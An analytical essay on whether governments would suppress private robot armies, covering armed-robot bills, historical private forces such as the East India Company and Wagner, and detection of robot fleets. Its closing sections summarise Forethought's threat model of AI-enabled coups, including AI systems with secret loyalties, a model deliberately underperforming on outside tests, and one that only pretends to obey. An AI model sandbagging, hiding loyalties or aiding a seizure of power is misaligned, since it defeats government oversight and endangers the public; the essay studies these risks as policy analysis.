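The House passed H.5444 on 20 May 2026 by 155 votes to 1, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026), although the roll call on the same page lists 154 votes in favour. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means the next day and was still there at the end of August.

The formal session had ended on 31 July, but new rules let legislators keep voting on any bill that had reached a conference committee by then, according to NEPM's *Massachusetts lawmakers pivot to campaign trail mode as regularly scheduled sessions end* (2026). These committees settle differences between House and Senate versions of a bill. H.5444 had no Senate version, so the new rules did not help it. It could still pass in an informal session, where a single member's objection can stop a bill.

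Before the deadline, Mintz had identified another route, adding the robot ban to a large economic development bill. That bill reached conference, but NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported in mid-November that negotiators had still not finished it. They have until 5 January 2027. Unless the ban is in the bill they agree on or passes separately, its sponsors will have to start again in the new session.

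Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore introduced the first version of the ban on armed robots in 2023. In July 2024 the Senate added a ban to that year's economic development bill, according to Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I* (2024). The ban did not become law, and the sponsors filed it again in January 2025.

In July 2025 representatives of Boston Dynamics, the industry group MassRobotics and a trade association for uncrewed vehicles testified in favour of the Senate's companion bill. Boston Dynamics says that a ban would protect the public and "bring stability to an emerging market". The company sells robot dogs to factories, so it also has good commercial reasons to stop hobbyists from putting guns on them. The bill seems to be stuck because the Senate is busy. That gives some support to the view that governments want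 to suppress private robotic force, but less to the view that they will do it quickly.

California's legislature passed AB 2681, a ban on armed robots, without a single vote against it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024. According to Mintz, Newsom thought the bill too restrictive because it would have prevented some beneficial uses of robots by the police. The veto also blocked the bill's limits on privately owned robots.

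The bill's author, Akilah Weber Pierson, then moved to the state senate and tried a milder version. It would have fined anyone operating an armed robot $100 to $2,000, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025), but it did not ban owning one. A fine of that size would be a small expense for anyone who could afford the robot. The bill never got out of committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB93* (2025). A New York bill, described in BillTrack50's *NY S03133* (2025), was in committee in January 2026.

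| Law or bill | Machines | What it forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal drone law (2018) | Armed drones | Operating them without FAA permission | In force |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Armed robots and drones | Making, modifying, selling, owning or operating them | Passed the House; in a Senate committee in August 2026 |
| Massachusetts H.5444, separate clause | All robots and drones | Using them to threaten, harass or restrain people | As above |
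| California SB 93 | Armed robots | Operating them | Died in committee |
| New York S3133 | Armed robots and drones | Making, modifying, selling or operating them | In committee in January 2026 |

### The robot makers' pledge

While legislatures were slow to act, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter in October 2022 pledging not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible. They did not object to the technology governments already used for defence and policing. The Robot Report, a trade publication, gave the group an innovation award for the letter.

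The pledge has no penalties, and a company can withdraw from it by publishing another letter. It does not bind customers who mount weapons on robots they have bought, or companies other than the six that signed, such as Tesla and Foundation. But the signers control the software in their machines, and a maker that honored the pledge could refuse to update a customer's armed robots or could disable them remotely. Either step would be harder for the customer to ignore than a $2,000 fine, and would also show that the maker still controlled machines it had sold.

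Boston Dynamics can drop its pledge, but it supports the Massachusetts bill, which would punish the same conduct with prison. That support is evidence that Boston Dynamics, at least, intends to keep its promise. The bill would also apply to competitors that have made no such pledge.

### South Africa, Switzerland and Russia

Other countries draw the line between permitted and forbidden force in different places. South Africa has one of the largest private security industries in the world, with more than half a million active guards, several times the number of police officers. A 2001 law requires guards and their employers to register with a government regulator, and guards who carry guns need firearm licences. A South African company may therefore employ an armed force larger than many armies inside the country, provided that the force guards property such as shops and houses and does not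 act as a military.

South Africa is much stricter about hiring force out for wars. A 1998 law bans mercenary activity, defined as taking part as a combatant in an armed conflict for private gain, and requires government permission to give military help to any party in a foreign conflict. In 2005 Mark Thatcher, the wealthy son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty under this law to helping finance a helicopter that plotters meant to use in a coup in Equatorial Guinea. He received a fine of three million rand and a suspended sentence. The case shows that a government can punish somebody for helping to supply a machine to a private force, even if that person does no fighting. Parliament passed a tougher law in 2006, but the government never brought it into effect.

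Switzerland hired out soldiers to foreign kings for centuries. Private gun ownership is common there, and many reservists keep their army rifles at home, but a Swiss citizen needs the government's permission to join a foreign army. Since 2015, a federal law has also banned companies operating from Switzerland from providing fighters for hostilities abroad. They must notify the foreign ministry before providing other security services abroad, and the ministry can forbid a contract. The law also applies to Swiss holding companies that control providers of such services, so an owner cannot avoid it simply by putting the fighters in a foreign subsidiary. A law on robot fleets might likewise apply to whoever controls the fleet, as well as the company whose name is on the equipment.

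On paper, Russia is as strict as Switzerland. Its criminal code bans mercenary activity and illegal armed groups, and although a 1992 law lets licensed companies provide guards, no law permits private military companies. Even so, the Wagner Group fought for years in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, and after its mutiny in June 2023 President Vladimir Putin said it did not legally exist. Earlier that year the government had allowed the oil company Gazprom Neft to set up its own security organisation. The criminal code is therefore a poor guide to Russia's attitude to private armies, because prosecutors can choose not to enforce a ban while a private force is useful to the government. The force's owner then depends on prosecutors continuing not to enforce it.

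International law adds little. The best-known text is the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross prepared. In September 2008, 17 governments endorsed it, including those of the United States, China and South Africa. Several dozen others have joined since, but Russia has not. The document restates what treaties and custom require in wartime of governments that hire private military companies, host their operations or have them based in their countries. It also recommends more than 70 good practices, such as licensing companies and checking their records.

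The Montreux Document does not ban or endorse private military companies. It creates no new duties and states that it is not legally binding, so a government that ignores its recommendations breaks no treaty. Governments must still meet obligations such as the duty to respect the Geneva Conventions, because they joined those conventions. Companies cannot sign the document, but an industry code of conduct from 2010 covers some of the same issues.

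The Montreux Document fits robots better than the law on mercenaries does. The treaty definition of a mercenary covers only a person who is recruited to fight and motivated by private gain, so it excludes robots. The Montreux Document instead defines military and security companies by the services they provide, which include operating and maintaining weapons systems. It would therefore cover a firm that rented armed robots to a government at war, even if the firm employed no fighters. But the document deals mainly with armed conflict and government contracts, so it would largely not apply to a billionaire who kept 50,000 robots at home for his own use in peacetime.

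### 100,000 unarmed robots

Suppose an American logistics company buys 100,000 American-made humanoid robots to move boxes. They are unarmed, but they are strong enough to hurt people and would do so if reprogrammed to. The company's chief executive controls all their software updates.

Owning this fleet would be legal under every law discussed above. The bans on private militias apply to people who organise, drill or train with one another. Gun law does not apply because the fleet has no guns, and the 2018 law covers only armed drones. The import ban of July 2026 exempts American-made robots. H.5444 would also allow the fleet, since it punishes owners of robots "equipped or mounted with a weapon" and its other prohibitions apply only to using a robot to threaten, harass or restrain a person. It also sets no fleet size above which a company must register its robots or share control of them.

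Now the chief executive writes the new software but does not install it. A prosecutor in Massachusetts, with H.5444 in force, might argue that the software makes each robot a weapon because its owner has redesigned it to injure people. The defence would reply that a robot cannot be mounted with itself and that the legislature plainly had guns and explosives in mind, and it would probably win. If the chief executive had worked with engineers, the prosecutor could try to charge them all with conspiring to commit assault. If he had used an AI system to write the code, there might be no other person involved, as a conspiracy charge requires.

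He could also buy 5,000 rifles and store them in the same building. He would have to comply with Massachusetts's strict firearms laws, but H.5444 would not prohibit keeping the rifles and robots together unless someone mounted a rifle on a robot. A court might treat the purchase as part of an attempted crime, but only if it had good evidence of his plans.

Existing weapons law offers a way to close the gap. The federal definition of a machine gun includes parts designed solely to convert an ordinary gun into one, so a dealer can go to prison for selling a small metal switch with no gun attached. California makes it a felony to possess materials with the intent to make a bomb without a permit. A legislature could treat attack software the way federal law treats the switch, or make it a crime to keep a robot fleet with the intent to use it as an army.

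Either law would be hard to enforce. Police can find a metal switch in a drawer, but a company can store software abroad and install it in an afternoon. A general-purpose robot that can already lift, push and hold may not need special attack software if its owner can remove the safeguards that stop it from following orders to do these things to a person. A prosecutor would then have no separate file to show the jury. Intent is also difficult to prove because the same robots move boxes every day.

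A legislature could avoid both problems by regulating who controls the robots. It could require any company with more than, say, 10,000 mobile robots to split the power to update them between people whom no single owner can dismiss. This rule would cover unarmed robots and would apply regardless of anyone's intentions. It would also inconvenience every large logistics company in the country, though most will never want to use their robots to attack anyone. Their lobbyists would therefore have a reason to oppose it that Boston Dynamics did not have in Massachusetts.

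## Why states suppress, license or use private armies

A ban on private armies matters only if rulers want to enforce it, as Russia's use of Wagner showed. Step 3 of the argument depends on governments suppressing private force. Many have done so, but others have licensed private armies, used them to fight wars, or left them alone because destroying them would have taken too many resources.

The political scientist Paul Staniland studies why governments crush some tiny armed groups and tolerate much stronger ones (Putz 2022, *Paul Staniland*). *Militias, Ideology, and the State* (Staniland 2015) describes four strategies governments use with such groups. Suppression means attacking a group until it collapses or gives in. Incorporation also ends the group's independence, but by absorbing it, for example by giving its fighters uniforms and a place in the police. Containment leaves the group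 in place and uses occasional raids to keep its violence at a level the government can tolerate. Collusion is active cooperation, from holding the police back to supplying guns.

In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos used loyal troops to break the private armies of his political rivals. Other politicians moved their own gunmen onto the government payroll, where many kept serving the same boss.

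Licensing is not among the four strategies, since militias seldom hold permits. As with collusion, the government gets something from the armed group, but a licence sets public conditions that a court can enforce. A government may contain a group because it is too weak to destroy it, or because destroying it isn't worth the trouble.

### When suppression pays

Suppose that rulers weigh four things. *B* is what a private force is worth to them, in fighting power, taxes or votes. *p* is the chance that it turns on them, and *L* is what they lose if it does. *C* is what it would cost to suppress the force, including the risk of starting a war. If they leave the force alone, they gain *B* and can expect to lose *pL*. If they suppress it, they pay *C*. So they should suppress it when

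*pL* − *B* > *C*

Suppose *L*, the loss of everything the rulers have, is 100. A security company with a few hundred guards might be worth 2 to them and have a 1% chance of turning on them. The expected loss is 1, which is less than the benefit, so the rulers would want the company to exist even if abolishing it were free, and they license it.

Now suppose the company grows until the chance is 10%, and it is still worth only 2. Leaving it alone then means a net loss of 8. If suppression costs 3, the rulers suppress it. If they wait until the company is so strong that suppression costs 20, they would still like to be rid of it, but they would have to spend 20 to avoid a loss of 8. They therefore tolerate it from weakness, and are 5 worse off than if they had suppressed it when that cost 3.

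The last row of the table adds a force that the rulers badly need, perhaps because they are losing a war. They keep this force even though it is as dangerous as the growing company and as easy to suppress.

| Force | *B* | *p* | *C* | *pL* − *B* | What rulers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard force | 2 | 0.01 | any | −1 | License it |
| Growing force | 2 | 0.10 | 3 | 8 | Suppress it |
| The same force, later | 2 | 0.10 | 20 | 8 | Tolerate it from weakness |
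| Growing force in a desperate war | 15 | 0.10 | 3 | −5 | Use it as an ally |

Rearranging the rule shows that rulers should act when the danger, *p*, exceeds (*B* + *C*)/*L*. This threshold is 5% for the growing company and rises to 22% once suppression costs 20. An owner who wants to be left alone can therefore make his force stronger or more useful, and making it more useful is less likely to alarm anyone.

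These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody can measure *p* in advance. The rule also counts only losses to the rulers. A private force that beats up strikers but would never attack a minister has a low *p*, however much harm it does. Governments are also seldom united, and a general who fears a private army may sit in cabinet with a minister who makes money from it.

Rulers judge the danger an armed group poses partly by its aims. Staniland argues that they suppress a weak group if its aims contradict their idea of the country, and work with a stronger one if they can accept its aims. He compares India and Pakistan, which inherited similar institutions from British rule. India's founders wanted a state that belonged to no single religion. Its governments have suppressed Sikh and Muslim militants, or worked with those who gave up their opposition. But they have made more than three dozen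 ceasefires and peace deals with armed groups in the north-east, most of which fight over language or tribe. Naga groups have continued to recruit and extort money under some of these deals. Pakistan's founders built the state on Islam, and its governments have often cooperated with Islamist militias while suppressing or containing ethnic ones.

He presents this as a first check of the theory, not a full test. Fear of Pakistan could explain some of India's harshness in Punjab and Kashmir, which both border Pakistan, although rebels in the north-east had foreign sponsors too. According to a review in E-International Relations, his later book, *Ordering Violence*, describes relations ranging from total war to alliance and again gives a large role to the ideological threat that governments perceive. Even open rebels can strike bargains with the state, which Staniland (2012), in *States, Insurgents,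 and Wartime Political Orders*, calls common in civil wars.

A rich robot owner who shares the government's politics and says so often may benefit from this, because officials may underestimate *p*. Staniland's opposite example is a workers' militia that demands redistribution. Some governments would treat it as an enemy even if it never attacked them.

### Gunmen who deliver votes

In a democracy, an armed group can deliver votes, which can be more useful to politicians than soldiers. *The Monopoly of Violence*, by Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, studies Colombia, where landowners and drug traffickers had formed right-wing paramilitary groups to fight left-wing guerrillas such as the FARC. In 1997 perhaps 90% of the paramilitaries joined a national organisation, the AUC. In 2001 its leaders and a number of politicians signed a secret document calling for the "refounding of the country", and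 the AUC began to steer national elections. A local peasant in the town of San Onofre said that a commander put the councillors' names in a bag, drew two, and threatened to kill them, along with other people picked at random, if his candidate lost.

Their model has a ruling party that faces an election while paramilitaries control some regions. Driving them out of a region brings a net benefit, *γ*, which is the extra tax revenue and security minus the cost of the operation. But people there can then vote as they like. The party should remove the paramilitaries only if

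*γ* + *φ*(*θ* − *m*)*R*/*N* > 0

Here *R* is the value of holding office, *N* is the number of equal-sized regions, and *φ* measures how strongly a change in the vote affects the party's chance of winning. The party's expected share of the region's vote is *m* above one half if the paramilitaries stay and *θ* above one half if they go. Suppose there are 100 regions, *φ* is 1, and office is worth 100. In one region the paramilitaries deliver 80% of the vote to a party that would get 40% in a free election, so *m* is 0.3 and *θ* is −0.1. Removing them lowers the party's chance of re-election by 0.4 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.4. If the net benefit of restoring order is less than that, the party leaves them in place. In the suppression rule, these votes are part of *B*.

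To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues used a database of massacres, kidnappings, illegal checkpoints and other incidents from newspapers and police reports. They counted paramilitary attacks per 1,000 inhabitants in each municipality from 1997 to 2001 and classed the top quarter of municipalities as areas of high paramilitary presence. Then they compared how voting changed in these areas and elsewhere between 1991 and 2006.

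After 2001, new parties, many linked to the paramilitaries, gained about 16 percentage points more in Senate elections in areas with a high paramilitary presence than elsewhere. Before 2001, such parties had averaged about 25% of the vote nationally. Adjusting for poverty, land inequality, drug crops and earlier political leanings reduced the gap to about 12 points in 2002 and 8 in 2006. President Álvaro Uribe also did better in these areas. Compared with the 1998 winner's vote, his 2006 vote was about 11 points higher there than elsewhere, or 6 points after the same adjustments.

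They also looked at where the paramilitaries lasted, using 319 municipalities where the groups had been active between 1999 and 2001. Municipalities where Uribe's 2002 vote share was ten points higher had about 0.014 more paramilitary attacks per 1,000 people in 2003–05, compared with an average of 0.21 in places with paramilitaries. That estimate is barely statistically significant. The pattern was stronger where the previous conservative president had done badly, which is where Uribe had most to gain from armed help. Places with both a high Uribe vote and a poor result for the previous conservative president showed no such effect before the AUC entered national politics.

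The evidence that paramilitaries delivered votes is stronger than the evidence that politicians spared them in return. Attacks are an imperfect measure of control, since a group nobody dares resist may not need to attack anyone. Uribe also negotiated the AUC's disarmament and later extradited 14 of its leaders, and the study finds no direct evidence of a formal alliance. But a shift to the right among voters does not fully explain the voting pattern. Senators who got a ten percentage point larger share of their votes from areas with high paramilitary presence were about 14 percentage points more likely to be arrested for links to paramilitaries. By May 2009 the courts had investigated, detained or convicted almost a third of Colombia's legislators over such links.

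The FARC had far less success in elections. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest this was because the guerrillas wanted to take over the state, so any politician who helped them grow would make his own overthrow more likely. The paramilitaries had no such aim. An owner who wants armed control of his own farms and mines can therefore offer politicians a deal without threatening their hold on power.

### The East India Company's army

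Wealthy European states used private force abroad for centuries before they gave it up. *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (Thomson, 1994) traces how rulers hired foreign regiments, chartered trading companies that could wage war, and commissioned privateers, private ships with permission to rob the enemy. *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), a blog review of the book, points out that a privateer required no government money up front. Queen Elizabeth and the other backers of one of Francis Drake's raids got back 47 times what they had put in. If a raid angered another king, the ruler could call it a private matter.

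These arrangements caused trouble later. Privateers who lost their work when a war ended often turned to piracy. British subjects who went off to fight for Latin American rebels endangered their government's claim to be neutral, and in 1819 Parliament banned them from enlisting. In 1856 the main European powers agreed to abolish privateering. Thomson argues that governments ended one practice after another as each caused quarrels with other states, until little was left, and that none of them had set out to end private violence as such. Larger navies must have helped too, by making privateers less useful.

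Her explanation depends on private force crossing borders. A billionaire who used robots only against people at home would give foreign governments much less reason to complain, and his own government might face little pressure to act.

The English East India Company had the largest of the company armies. It began in 1600 as a trading venture, won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and by the early 1800s had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. States found such companies hard to control. In 1741 the Hudson's Bay Company's men fired on two Royal Navy ships that had come to spend the winter at their fort. After British forces took the French town of Pondichéry in India in 1761, the East India Company's local governor demanded it as company property, and the government gave in when he threatened to stop supplying the king's troops.

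Britain took over the East India Company slowly, by changing the law. From 1767 Parliament made the company pay £400,000 a year, which gave the treasury an interest in the company's conquests. By 1773 the company couldn't pay and had to borrow £1.4 million from the government. Thomson recounts that when the company complained that ministers were interfering with its property, they answered that all property exists for "the good of the community". An act of 1784 put the company's political and military business under a government board. In 1813 Parliament declared that the Crown was sovereign over the company's territories, and in 1833 it ended the company's remaining trade monopoly.

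The East India Company kept its army until 1858, when Parliament transferred its territories and forces to the Crown in response to a revolt by its own soldiers. Indian troops of the company's Bengal army had mutinied in May 1857, and the revolt had spread across northern India. Thousands of the company's European soldiers protested that they had not been consulted about the transfer, and about 10,000 took a discharge instead of serving the queen. The company survived as a shell until 1874.

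This was incorporation, and it took 74 years from the creation of the board. The company was valuable for most of that time, but Parliament could wait because the company's directors and shareholders lived in London under British law. The company's privileges also ran for fixed terms, so Parliament could take some back at each renewal. An army of similar size would have been much harder to absorb if its owner had lived beside it in India.

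### From Homestead to Blair Mountain

American employers built private forces at home, often with government approval. In the 1860s Pennsylvania let railways, and then mines and ironworks, hire their own police. The company paid each officer's wages and a one-dollar fee to the state for his commission, which gave him police powers.

Other companies hired guards from the Pinkerton detective agency. In 1892 Henry Clay Frick, who ran Carnegie Steel, shut union workers out of the company's mill at Homestead, near Pittsburgh, and sent for about 300 Pinkertons. They came up the river on two barges before dawn on 6 July. Workers and townspeople met them at the landing, and the two sides fought for most of the day. At least seven workers and three Pinkertons died before the Pinkertons surrendered. The crowd beat many of the guards as they came ashore.

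After the private force lost, the governor sent about 8,000 state militiamen, who protected the company as it reopened the mill with new workers. In 1893 Congress forbade the federal government to employ Pinkertons or similar guards. Federal law still allowed private companies to hire them, though many states restricted bringing in armed guards from elsewhere.

In late August 1921, about 10,000 armed coal miners marched towards Logan County, West Virginia, where mine owners had kept the union out. Sheriff Don Chafin held the ridge at Blair Mountain with some 3,000 deputies, mine guards and volunteers. Although this force was officially public, its funding was largely private, and coal companies had paid for many of the deputies. Hired planes dropped home-made bombs on the miners, apparently without killing anyone. The army sent bombers too, but used them only for observation. When federal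 troops arrived in early September, most of the miners gave up or went home. Many were war veterans who didn't want to fight the army.

West Virginia then indicted hundreds of miners, some of them for treason, but did not prosecute Chafin's side for the bombing. Chafin went to prison a few years later, but for breaking the Prohibition laws.

At both places a government had ample power to suppress the company's men but acted against the workers instead. The guards had never threatened the governor, so *p* in the rule was close to zero, and politicians gained a good deal from friendly mine and mill owners. That changed when the guards began to lose politicians votes. In 1929 company police in Pennsylvania beat a miner named John Barcoski to death. Gifford Pinchot campaigned against the system the next year, won the governorship, and cancelled the commissions in 1931.

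Step 3 of the argument is therefore strongest when the private force could threaten the rulers, and weak when the machines only guard property against the poor. A government might license robots to keep hungry people off a farm, sparing its police the job, just as Pennsylvania sold commissions for a dollar. The owner's title would still depend on the state, because the state could withdraw the licence, though it might not want to.

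### Wagner's march on Moscow

Russia's rulers kept Wagner because they needed it. In early 2023 Wagner had perhaps 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, most of them convicts, and it led the long assault on the city of Bakhmut. President Putin later said the state had paid about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, for Wagner's upkeep in one year.

Wagner's owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was quarrelling openly with the defence ministry. In June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have brought Wagner under its command. On the night of 23 June Prigozhin led his men out of Ukraine. They seized the southern military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, almost without a fight, and sent a column up the motorway towards Moscow. On the way they shot down several military aircraft and killed more than a dozen airmen. Prigozhin called off the march the next day,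 after the president of Belarus brokered a deal, and said his men had come within 200 kilometres of the capital.

The state dropped the criminal charges. In July the defence ministry reported that Wagner had handed over more than 2,000 pieces of heavy equipment, including tanks, and about 20,000 small arms. On 23 August Prigozhin died in a plane crash. Many of his men moved to units the ministry controlled.

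Putin probably judged *p* to be low, since Prigozhin owed him nearly everything. The mutiny also exposes a flaw in the rule, which treats *p* and *C* as separate. Prigozhin rebelled because the ministry was about to take his army away. An attempt to suppress or absorb a private force can cause the revolt it is meant to prevent, so rulers who have let one grow may put off acting even when delay increases the danger.

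### Private robots in Ukraine and Haiti

Governments have begun to authorise private robotic force, so far because they lacked enough protection. In late 2025 Ukraine began a trial that lets companies form their own air-defence groups to protect sites such as factories and power plants from Russian drones. The groups can use remotely controlled gun turrets. The defence ministry must approve each group, which works within the air force's command system. In 2026 the ministry reported that a group in the Kharkiv region had shot down its first drones.

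These groups' guard machines are valuable to a country under nightly attack because they can shoot down drones over a refinery, and a few turrets on a refinery roof don't endanger the government. The air force's control over targets matters as much as the groups' small size. If companies could choose their own targets, hundreds of such groups might one day threaten the government.

Haiti's arrangement is much riskier. Gangs control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and the police cannot dislodge them. In March 2025 a task force under the prime minister began attacking the gangs with small drones carrying explosives. Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the American security firm Blackwater, has helped with these attacks. Human Rights Watch counted more than 1,200 deaths from the drone operations by January 2026. One strike in September 2025 killed eight children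 in the Cité Soleil district. The government has published so little that outsiders cannot tell which strikes involved the company's staff.

Prince said in August 2025 that he had a ten-year agreement under which his company, Vectus, would also help collect taxes on goods crossing the border from the Dominican Republic. The East India Company also combined soldiers with tax collection. Vectus is tiny by comparison and works for the government, so it is not a private robot army. But a government that depends on a contractor for both firepower and revenue would find it hard to dismiss that contractor.

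### What carries over to machines

Human private armies could turn on rulers because the soldiers were angry, as in the Indian Rebellion of 1857, or because their commander was, as in the Wagner mutiny of 2023. Replacing the soldiers with robots removes the first risk but not the second. This makes a private army safer for a ruler who trusts its owner and more dangerous for one who doesn't. Regular armies have already begun to use robots in place of soldiers. *War by Other Means* (Severini 2026) describes an assault near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi in December 2024 in which drones and armed ground vehicles overran Russian positions. No Ukrainian soldiers were on the battlefield, although people piloted the machines remotely.

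The owner of a robot army would lack some advantages that Prigozhin had. In Rostov, soldiers and police mostly stood aside, and some residents brought Wagner's men food and cheered them as they left. Wagner's men were Russians who had fought in the war. Robots would probably get no such welcome, and regular troops would have fewer qualms about shooting at them.

Paramilitaries in Colombia helped politicians win elections, which gave those politicians a reason to leave the paramilitaries alone. Owners of private robot armies could offer the same bargain. Robots outside a polling station might frighten voters as effectively as gunmen do, and cameras could record who turned up.

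General-purpose robots can also make a force more valuable to rulers, because they do civilian work. In the example, rulers suppressed the growing guard company, which was worth 2 to them. Suppose a warehouse fleet poses the same danger but also moves a tenth of the country's goods and is worth 10. Then *pL* − *B* is 10 − 10, or zero, and rulers would gain nothing by suppressing the fleet. They would do better to leave the robots at work and control what could turn them into soldiers, such as weapons and software updates.

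Governments would also have less time to change their minds. Wagner took years to grow from a small group into an army, and its recruiting tours of Russian prisons were easy to notice. If the owner of a fleet of working robots already had the weapons, one update could make the fleet much more dangerous. The cost of suppression might then rise from 3 to 20 in a day, so a government that waited for the fleet to look like an army could miss the chance to suppress it at the lower cost.

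Severini thinks that governments will become dependent on the firms that make their military machines, as the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic already suggests. During the 2026 war with Iran, he writes, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription used to control unmanned weapons, and the cost of each drone doubled. He considers nationalising such a firm an illusory option, because the firm's value lies in its ability to keep inventing and its engineers could leave for a competitor.

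He is probably right about a government that wants to keep the firm's products coming. But a government that feared a coup would only need to stop the robots already built, and it could do that even if every engineer resigned. A government using the firm's machines to fight a war would be in a harder position, because it would have to give up those weapons to remove the threat. Putin was in roughly that position with Wagner before June 2023.

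Rulers could also enforce a licence on armed robots in a way they never could on human guards. The Pennsylvania governor could cancel a company policeman's commission, but the man still had his gun and his employer. A government could require that an armed robot fire only after receiving a coded signal from the military, or that its weapon stop working unless officials renew the permission every month. That would lower *p* while keeping most of *B*. The East India Company's privileges ran for about twenty years at a time, and its soldiers could have kept shooting after they lapsed. A robot with an expired code could not fire unless its owner had already removed the lock, which might be possible because the owner keeps the robot in his own building and employs people who understand its software.

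## Whether a government could notice and stop a private robot army in time

Russia's government funded the Wagner mercenary group and could watch it grow, but a government might get far less warning from a fleet of working robots. If one software update can turn the fleet into an army, officials have to learn of the owner's plan before he sends the update, and be able to stop him.

### What an owner cannot easily hide

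It is hard to build 50,000 robots without anyone noticing. The builder needs a large factory, and suppliers who know how many motors and batteries they have delivered. Charging the robots also takes a lot of electricity. If each draws one kilowatt, 50,000 charging together draw 50 megawatts, about the average consumption of 40,000 American homes. The owner would have to apply to a utility for a connection that big. Buyers of explosives need federal permits. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so a government that wants to know who is training very powerful AI can start with those factories' sales records.

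In its April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought thought these obstacles were enough for the time being. It reasoned that raising a serious military force takes many people a long time, so somebody would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national one.

Factory orders and electricity bills reveal only that a robot fleet exists. A logistics company with 100,000 box-moving robots would have both for ordinary reasons. To find out whether its owner was planning an attack, an inspector would have to look for whatever could turn the robots into soldiers, mainly weapons and software.

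Suppose inspectors visit each of the company's sites once a year, on a random date, and the conversion takes a week. The chance that they visit any particular site during that week is 1 in 52, or about 2%. If the company converts the robots at 500 sites in the same week, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them is 1 − (51/52)^500, which is more than 99.9%. But the inspectors would also have to recognise what they found. They would recognise crates of rifles, but new software would look like a routine update unless they could read and test it. Even if they understood it at once, the government would have only a few days to act.

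### The quarrel about informers

Commenters on *The benevolence of the butcher* disagreed about whether the authorities would find out about a private robot army in time. One argued that governments would prevent private armies, since most of what stops strong paramilitaries today would still work in a world with AGI. Another replied that one of those safeguards is the need to organise many people in secret. "An AI army doesn't snitch", he or she wrote, so one person in full control of it could seize power as the generals did in Myanmar, without worrying about whether the FBI would find out beforehand or the public would go along. Another participant agreed, adding that an owner with AGI and robots would not have to persuade anyone to work for him.

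The defender conceded that a coup is easier when nobody has to coordinate a crowd, and that armies find it much harder to check an AI product than a physical weapon. But coordination was not the only obstacle, the defender argued, because governments would also be watching. The defender asked whether the objector expected defence officials to overlook the possibility, to be unable to monitor it well enough, or to lack the political power to impose safeguards.

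The objector did not choose among these, but instead called private military companies "a bad example" and worried more about a general or head of state misusing an army that the government had already automated. That left the defender's question open, at least for private owners.

Officials have probably thought of the possibility by now. The American security assessment behind the robot import ban of July 2026 warned that hostile actors could commandeer robots remotely, and anyone who worries about a Chinese company doing this can imagine an American one doing it. Monitoring is harder, for the reasons an inspector would find in the warehouse. Other commenters in the thread were pessimistic about political power. They thought a government would depend on the owners' goods, perhaps even to run its own AI systems, and would have less and less reason to care what everyone else thought. The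 owners could get what they wanted by lobbying and capturing regulators. An owner with that much influence might never need to hide his fleet, because he could prevent inspections.

The defender also argued that if AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, it becomes easier to build an army that reports to one person, but also one that follows the law. An owner would gain little from 50,000 robots that refused to attack a police station. But the owner may be the designer or the designer's employer. Even a designer who sincerely wanted law-abiding robots would have trouble building them, according to Forethought, because in a constitutional crisis different authorities disagree about what is legal. Some preparations for a coup may also be legal, such as Forethought's example of building a hidden loyalty into an AI system. So law-abiding robots protect the government only if someone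 other than their owner can check how their makers trained them.

### Forethought's three risk factors

Forethought examines the worry about secrecy most fully. It assumes an AI that is better than the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The AI can also control robots good enough to replace soldiers and labourers. No such system existed in April 2025, but many researchers and company leaders thought one could plausibly exist within five or ten years. If each copy needed no more computation than a human brain, one company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

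Forethought thinks a coup would be much more likely if one developer were far ahead of all the others, but it doesn't assume this. It also doesn't assume that people have learned to make AI reliably obey them. An ambitious executive might use a system that only pretends to be obedient, and later lose power to it.

Three features of such AI would make coups easier. First, AI staff could be openly loyal to a single person. This matters most for heads of state and generals, who already have institutions to fill with such staff.

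An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for somebody else, as a human spy does. Unlike a spy, it could be in thousands of places at once, since many systems might be derived from a few compromised ones.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Developers will also keep their most dangerous systems in-house, and executives may keep them from most of their own employees. In April 2025, no rule required companies to publicly disclose what their internal models could do. A model with a secret loyalty could deliberately underperform when outsiders tested it, so the government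 would not know how far behind it was.

### A secret build-up

These factors give a private owner two main ways to gain military force. One is to build an army quickly and in secret. Forethought thinks AI from a single developer could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If machines also did the manufacturing, no workers would be there to notice what the factory was making.

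Forethought illustrates this with a company that automates its own research and then replaces all its employees. It raises trillions of dollars and builds vast numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture weapons, uses them against senior officials and declares himself head of state.

The owner in this story needs secrecy only for the conversion at the end. A company that has raised trillions of dollars is hard to miss, and the government has noticed it. But officials are worried about the wrong threat, monopoly prices, and they act only after the company can defend itself. Their attempt to break it up then sets off the coup, much as the defence ministry's order to sign contracts set off Wagner's mutiny.

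This route works only if physical production speeds up along with research. A new weapon design still needs materials, machine tools and testing, and if those still take years, the government has years to notice the build-up. The route could also fail if other developers had AI nearly as good, because the government could use those developers' AI to search for a build-up and prepare defences. It could also fail if people still worked in the factories, or if the robots refused to make weapons without government approval. Forethought wants officials to supervise advanced AI weapons research so closely that no company can do it alone.

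### Hidden control of the state's robots

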